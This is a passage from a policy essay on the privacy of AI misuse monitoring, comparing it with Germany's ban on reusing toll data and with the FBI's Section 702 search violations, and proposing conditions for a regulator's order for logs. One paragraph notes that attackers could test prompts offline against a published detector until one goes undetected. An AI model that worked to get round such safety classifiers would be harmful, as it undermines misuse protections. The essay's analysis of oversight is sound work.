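Anthropic's detector searches for serious misuse, such as work on cyberattacks or biological weapons, and for signs of stolen credentials. The provider writes the list of what to search for and can add to it. The same software that recognises questions about malware could recognise questions about organising a union, leaking documents to a journalist or switching to a competitor's model. A government could also order the provider to expand the list, and the customer might have no way to notice.

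Attestation helps only a little here. It would show that the program had changed, but a provider has good reasons to update a misuse detector every week, and each update produces a new fingerprint. A customer who sees 52 fingerprints a year will probably stop asking about them. If the detector is a language model, a small change to its instructions can make it look for something entirely different, so the fingerprint has to cover the instructions and the model as well as the surrounding program.

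Publishing each version of the detector would let outsiders check for new targets. It would also let attackers test prompts on their own computers until one went undetected. This is a real risk, since even the classifiers that researchers have tested against ordinary attacks miss many of them. A provider could instead publish only the list of categories and let an auditor confirm, under a confidentiality agreement, that the detector follows it. Customers would have to trust the auditor, but an auditor has less to gain than the provider does from reading a bank's prompts or adding a category to please a government.

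The alert's six-bit limit also reduces this kind of abuse slightly, because six bits can't carry a conversation, but a single bit is enough to mark an account as belonging to a union organiser. A provider that decides what to look for may be legally responsible for the monitoring as a controller in its own right, wherever the text is held.

### Whose privacy the designs protect

*Anti-Regulatory AI* (2025) argues that companies can use protective technologies such as encryption and synthetic data to influence the law and avoid regulation. A company adopts a technique that appears to improve privacy, then argues that the rules do not cover its use of data. The tool may work as the company claims and still leave regulators with less to examine.

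Some of this applies to the 2026 designs. A provider that doesn't store the text can tell a court, a regulator or an injured person that it has nothing to hand over. In the New York copyright case, the order to preserve ChatGPT conversations didn't cover customers with zero data retention, because OpenAI had no text to preserve. This benefits users when a request is excessive. But an investigator who wants to know whether a model helped with a crime would have to ask the customer, and may first have to find out which customer it was. British Columbia's government is still waiting for the Tumbler Ridge shooter's chats, even though it knows which company to ask.

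But the evidence for avoidance as a motive is weak. Regulated customers pushed Anthropic to do this, largely because their own regulators require them to control their data. A design that lets a bank's supervisor inspect records in the bank's storage could make oversight easier. Apeksha Kaushik, an analyst at Gartner, told CBINEWS that such models may help organisations meet rules like the GDPR, depending on how companies implement them and what regulators decide. Using the technology doesn't by itself put anyone outside the GDPR, because software that reads and classifies a person's messages is already processing their data. The paper's criticism would be fair if a company claimed otherwise.

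The larger problem is that these systems protect companies better than they protect the people who work for them. Wells Fargo, one of the banks that helped with Anthropic's design, described its appeal: "We keep custody of our data while Anthropic operates the detection." The bank's data includes whatever its employees type. The engineer at the pump manufacturer who asked an agent about her exit terms would have had some reason to prefer that Anthropic hold the text, because only an approved reviewer could open it there, and only after it was flagged. With Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, the text goes into her employer's cloud account, and her employer writes the access rules.

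Under plain zero retention, the only copy might have been the one on her laptop. The new designs create a record that the provider didn't keep before, and anyone who sues the manufacturer can ask for it. An employer could reduce the harm by letting the detector read the storage but allowing staff to open only the sessions named in an alert, with a second person's approval. Anthropic's design would allow such a rule, since customers set their own access policies and audit logs, but the announcement doesn't require one.

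None of this applies to personal accounts. OpenAI's system is for eligible businesses and API customers, and the Free, Plus, Go and Pro plans keep their existing settings. Anthropic's personal plans also keep their ordinary retention terms. Someone who asks ChatGPT about an illness from a personal account cannot negotiate over who may read the question, as a bank can, and still depends on OpenAI's rules for its own staff.

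## Restrictions on access and reuse, and how well they have held

Most people can't move their conversations out of a provider's reach, so their privacy depends on rules about who may search the records and why. Governments have tried such rules on other records for about two decades. In Germany, a briefly worded ban has kept police out of road-toll data. In the United States, FBI staff broke court-approved rules for years when searching a foreign intelligence database.

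### Germany's ban on reusing toll data

Germany charges lorries by distance on its motorways, so the toll operator, Toll Collect, records where and when they travel. Police could use the same records to trace a suspect, but the toll law permits use of the data only for the toll. It also forbids anyone to transfer, use or seize the data under any other law, according to a 2005 paper from the research service of the Bundestag, Germany's parliament.

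The ban on seizure is the most important part of the German law. Police seldom need a special law to obtain records, because criminal procedure gives them a general power to demand evidence, and the ban blocks that power from the start. In Singapore, the equivalent power overrode a minister's assurance about TraceTogether until a later statute narrowed it.

Officials have tried several times to loosen the restriction on toll data. While the original toll law was in force, an interior minister announced a bill to lift it. In *Bundesregierung will den gläsernen Autofahrer*, the Humanistische Union, a civil liberties group, objected that parliament had approved the toll system only on the condition that the data be restricted. In 2014, when the government planned a toll for cars, the federal criminal police asked for access to its data almost as soon as the bill became known. In June 2017, police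 arrested a lorry driver for a murder in the town of Endingen, partly thanks to Austrian toll data, and German justice ministers discussed giving investigators German toll data as well. On its page *Mautdaten*, the liberal party FDP called the idea a broken promise and unconstitutional.

The ban stayed in place through all of this. A 2021 government bill in the Bundestag clarified that officials could use toll data for statistics and as evidence to recover unpaid tolls or impose fines, but those uses are much closer to charging a toll than a murder investigation is.

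A statutory ban can therefore withstand pressure to make exceptions for serious cases. Breaches are fairly easy to notice, since a prosecutor who relied on toll data would normally have to show it to the defence, though an informal tip from the operator to the police would be harder to detect. Because of the ban, German investigators may have to do without evidence that their Austrian colleagues can use, and parliament could still repeal it.

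### Improper searches at the FBI

Section 702 of the US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, added in 2008, lets intelligence agencies collect the messages of foreigners abroad from American companies without a warrant for each person. The collection also includes messages from Americans who write to those foreigners. The FBI receives only part of the collection, covering about 3% of targets in 2025, and its staff can search that part for an American's name, phone number or email address. They must be looking for foreign intelligence, have specific facts that suggest they will find it, and avoid retrieving much else.

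*A Review of the Federal Bureau of Investigation's Querying Practices* (2025), by the Department of Justice's internal watchdog, the Office of the Inspector General, describes how these rules failed. The department's lawyers, who check the FBI's searches, found few problems at first, but improper searches increased from about 2016. Many came from "batch jobs", in which one justification covered a long list of names, so a single mistake could produce thousands of improper searches.

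In 2018 the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which had also supervised the phone records programme, found that the FBI's practice violated the statute and the Constitution. FBI staff didn't have to write down why they were searching for information about an American, as staff at other agencies did. The FBI began requiring a reason in 2019, but let staff choose one from a ready-made list.

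The improper searches continued in 2020 and 2021, when FBI staff searched Section 702 data for people arrested during protests, suspects in the attack on the Capitol, members of Congress and more than 19,000 donors to one congressional campaign. Court opinions released in 2023 revealed over 278,000 improper searches, according to the encyclopedia article *FBI Section 702 query violations*. Some were accidental, because the software searched Section 702 data by default whenever someone looked up a name in the FBI's other files.

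The FBI then changed its software as well as its instructions:

- From mid-2021, staff had to choose to include Section 702 data, and a lawyer had to approve large batches.
- From late 2021, staff had to explain each search for an American in their own words.
- From 2022, searches for politicians or journalists needed approval from the FBI's deputy director.
- From 2023, staff who repeatedly broke the rules could lose access.

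In April 2024, Congress put several of these measures into law through the Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act (RISAA). The act also required a supervisor or lawyer to approve almost every search for an American, and the DOJ to audit each one within 180 days. It banned most searches made only to find evidence of a crime.

Over the following year, DOJ lawyers reviewed about 9,089 searches and found that 127 broke the rules. Of these, 68 lacked a proper basis, mostly because of typing errors or forgotten search limits. The inspector general considers this a substantial improvement but warns that one year is too short to show it will last. The inspector general's office relied on the lawyers' findings and did not re-examine individual searches.

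### What the yearly counts can show

The published figures use two counting methods. The older one counts every search, so ten searches for the same email address count as ten. The newer one counts each different search term once.

| Year | Every search | Different search terms |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | Up to 3.4 million | 2,964,643 |
| 2022 | About 200,000 | 119,383 |
| 2023 | Not published | 57,094 |
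| 2024 | Not published | 5,518 |
| 2025 | Not published | 7,413 |

The figures in the first column come from Just Security's *The Truth Behind Section 702 Query Statistics*. In the second column, the 2021 figure comes from the 2022 report by ODNI, the office that oversees the US intelligence agencies. The 2022 figure comes from a government fact sheet, *Section 702 By the Numbers* (2026), and the later figures come from ODNI's *Annual Statistical Transparency Report* (2026).

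Mixing the two methods can exaggerate a fall. Comparing about 200,000 searches in 2022 with 57,094 search terms in 2023 gives a drop of 71%, but the newer method alone gives 52%. By the newer method, the number of different search terms still fell by more than 99% between 2021 and 2025. Most of that fall came in 2022, after the FBI changed the software's default setting, so many of the 2021 searches were probably run by people who had no interest in Section 702 data.

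Other details complicate the comparison. If one name in a batch of 50 belongs to an American, the FBI counts all 50 as searches for Americans. One American may also account for several search terms, such as a name, a passport number and two email addresses. The FBI's reporting year runs from December to November, which is one reason the inspector general's figure of 9,089 searches doesn't match either of the neighbouring yearly totals.

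Uncounted searches are a bigger problem. In August 2024, DOJ lawyers learned that FBI staff were using a filter to list everyone in contact with a foreign target and open a chosen person's messages. The FBI didn't treat this as a search, so it recorded no reasons for it and the DOJ didn't audit it. The FBI disabled the filter in early 2025, but the DOJ told the court that it lacked the historical data to check past use. Goitein (2026), in testimony published by the Brennan Center, accepts that official reviews suggest a lower rate of violations, but points out that the true rate is unknown.

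The problem may extend beyond the FBI. In a March 2026 ruling, the court told intelligence agencies to redesign their filters to follow the search rules, according to The American Prospect (2026), which cites a New York Times account of government talking points. The ruling remained secret after the legal deadline for releasing it passed in September, according to Baratta (2026), in *Trump Administration Ignores Statutory Deadline to Declassify FISA Court Opinion*.

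A lower count can also be a bad sign. Several officials told the inspector general they feared colleagues were avoiding searches they ought to run. Some increases may be beneficial, since searches to meet legal duties to disclose evidence, for example to defendants, rose from 113 to 1,081 in a year, and some may have helped the people on trial.

### A power that expired and continued

An expiry clause ends a law on a fixed date unless legislators renew it, which gives them a regular chance to demand changes. The 2024 reforms were part of such a renewal, but an amendment to require a warrant for searches about Americans failed in the House by a single vote.

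The U.S. Congress postponed the expiry of Section 702 from April 30 to June 12, 2026 (U.S. Congress, 2026), then let the law lapse. Collection continued because the court had approved another year of it in March. *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (Sledge, 2026) reports that agencies can continue until March 17, 2027. The government wants Congress to restore the law, and opponents want a warrant requirement first. *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026) reports that on November 18 it was still undecided whether the annual defence bill would include the renewal.

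RISAA also set the DOJ's duty to audit every search to expire by April 20, 2026. The DOJ can continue the audits voluntarily, but even on that date the duty would end almost eleven months before the collection does. An audit duty should last as long as anyone can search the data.

### What an outsider can check

Deletion dates limit how much data anyone can reuse, but they don't always hold. Digi forgot to delete its test database, and a court ordered OpenAI to keep chats it had promised to remove. It is hard for outsiders to confirm a deletion, because a file missing from one place may still exist in another. An auditor could plant invented accounts and search for them after the deadline, including in backups, but this would only catch a careless operator.

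Separate storage makes casual or accidental searches harder. The FBI's default setting had a similar effect by making staff take an extra step to reach the Section 702 data. Neither prevents deliberate misuse by an organisation that controls both databases. Separation is stronger, and easier to verify, when two organisations hold the records, as the phone companies and the NSA did after 2015.

Anthropic promises that reviewers can't suppress or modify the log of access to its 30-day store of conversations. One common way to build such a log is to give each entry a fingerprint calculated from its own text and the previous entry's fingerprint, so that changing an entry changes every later fingerprint. An operator that controls the whole log could still recalculate all the fingerprints, but if it sends the latest one to an outside auditor every day, the auditor would notice if anyone rewrote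 an earlier day.

Even a perfect chain contains only the events that some program wrote to it. The FBI's filter made no entries, so it would have left no broken links.

| Rule | What an outsider can check | What depends on trusting the operator |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on other uses | The law's text, and any use in open court | That nobody passes on data informally |
| Audited searches | The recorded searches, if the auditor is independent | That every search is recorded |
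| Expiry clause | The date and what the law allows afterwards | That collection really stops |
| Deletion date | Whether planted test records disappear | That no other copies exist |
| Separate storage | Whether different organisations hold the data | Separation within one organisation |
| Access log | Changes to old entries, if outsiders hold the fingerprints | That every tool makes an entry |

### The case for a short list of threats

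De Mello Barreto argues in *Balancing Safety and Privacy* (2025), a commentary for the Institute for Law & AI, that governments may be justified in requiring AI companies to monitor for misuse but should focus on the most serious threats. The commentary names two, biological weapons and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure.

The paper compares two existing US legal duties. Companies must report child sexual abuse material they find but don't have to look for it, and courts have upheld the duty partly for that reason. A similar rule for AI misuse might encourage companies not to look for it. Banks must keep records on customers and report certain transactions. The Supreme Court upheld the law requiring this in 1974, partly because it covered specific kinds of transaction and gave the government no direct access to the records without legal process.

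AI conversations reveal much more than bank transactions. In *Carpenter* (2018), the Supreme Court extended constitutional protection to phone location records, partly because they are so revealing. De Mello Barreto thinks courts could be suspicious of blanket monitoring of AI chats for the same reason. A search limited to a few defined dangers and clearly linked to the harm it is meant to prevent would be easier to defend.

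A short list doesn't make the alerts more accurate, and an even larger share would probably be false because attempts to build biological weapons are far rarer than fraud. Disturbing so many innocent people is justified because one real attempt could kill thousands, but that reasoning doesn't extend to fraud or drug dealing.

The main objection is that such lists grow. RISAA, the law that tightened the limits on FBI searches, also added international drug trafficking to the definition of foreign intelligence, and the court approved collection for that purpose in April 2025. A rule can also expand without an amendment. US banks must report cash transactions above $10,000. That threshold stayed the same for more than fifty years while prices rose more than sevenfold, so the rule came to cover much smaller sums in real terms.

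The German toll law shows that the permitted uses of data don't inevitably expand. De Mello Barreto proposes a similar ban on using the data for other purposes, even when a search uncovers another crime, and an independent board to watch for new uses. A legislature can always permit more uses, but if each addition requires a new statute, it at least has to do so in public.

### A regulator asks for security logs

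In a hypothetical example, a regulator worries that someone is using an AI model to develop a biological weapon. It asks the provider for six months of security logs covering all 30 million accounts.

The request would intrude on everyone's privacy and reveal very little. Sign-in records contain addresses, devices and times, but no prompts, so a virology student and an attacker could look the same. The regulator could select everyone who signs in from a biology department, but most of them would be ordinary biologists.

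The logs become useful once the provider has specific accounts to start from. Suppose its classifier and reviewers have confirmed that 12 accounts sought help with a weapon. It can use the logs to look for other accounts that the same people may control, much as Anthropic used sign-in records to connect a reseller with accounts that Anthropic had banned. The provider finds 400 linked accounts, but 340 of them share only a university's network address. That leaves 60 to examine more closely, or one in every 500,000 accounts.

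An acceptable order would need conditions such as these:

1. The provider searches only for accounts linked to a confirmed attempt to develop, obtain or use a biological weapon. An interest in dangerous viruses is not enough.
2. A judge approves the starting accounts after seeing the evidence against each one.
3. The provider runs the search itself, using account codes, network addresses, device identifiers and sign-in times from the past 90 days. The regulator gets no copy of the log.
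4. An address that more than 20 accounts share doesn't count as a link without other evidence.
5. Two reviewers confirm each match before the regulator hears of it. The regulator needs a further court order to learn the person's name or read their conversations.
6. Nobody may transfer, use or seize the results under another law, except to prevent an immediate threat to someone's life.
7. The provider deletes its working copy when the search ends, and all unconfirmed matches within 30 days.
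8. Every tool that can open the records, including filters and test software, makes a log entry before it displays anything. An independent auditor receives the log's latest fingerprint each day.
9. The auditor examines every search and the software behind it. Each year it publishes the number of searches, people affected, real cases found and rules broken. If the counting method changes, it publishes both versions for that year.
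10. The regulator informs people whose accounts it examined once this can no longer harm an investigation, and they can sue over an improper search.
11. The power expires after two years unless legislators renew it, but the audits continue until the provider has deleted the last record. Adding another threat requires a new statute.

US law may require the judge's approval. The constitutional limits on government searches generally don't apply when a company searches its own records voluntarily, but they may apply if the government orders the search. Courts have also begun to examine searches of stored data separately from its collection. According to Just Security, an appeals court did so in 2019 for data collected under Section 702, and a trial court later found the searches in that case unconstitutional because the government had no warrant.

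The eighth condition is the most likely to fail. An engineer who builds a convenient filter may not think of it as a search tool, as the FBI didn't, so the auditor has to examine the software as well as the log. Approvals also take time, so the exception for threats to life would have to cover an attack that seemed only hours away.

This search would miss a careful attacker whose questions never triggered the classifier. The regulator's original request would also have missed the attacker, because six months of sign-in records would not have shown what they asked.
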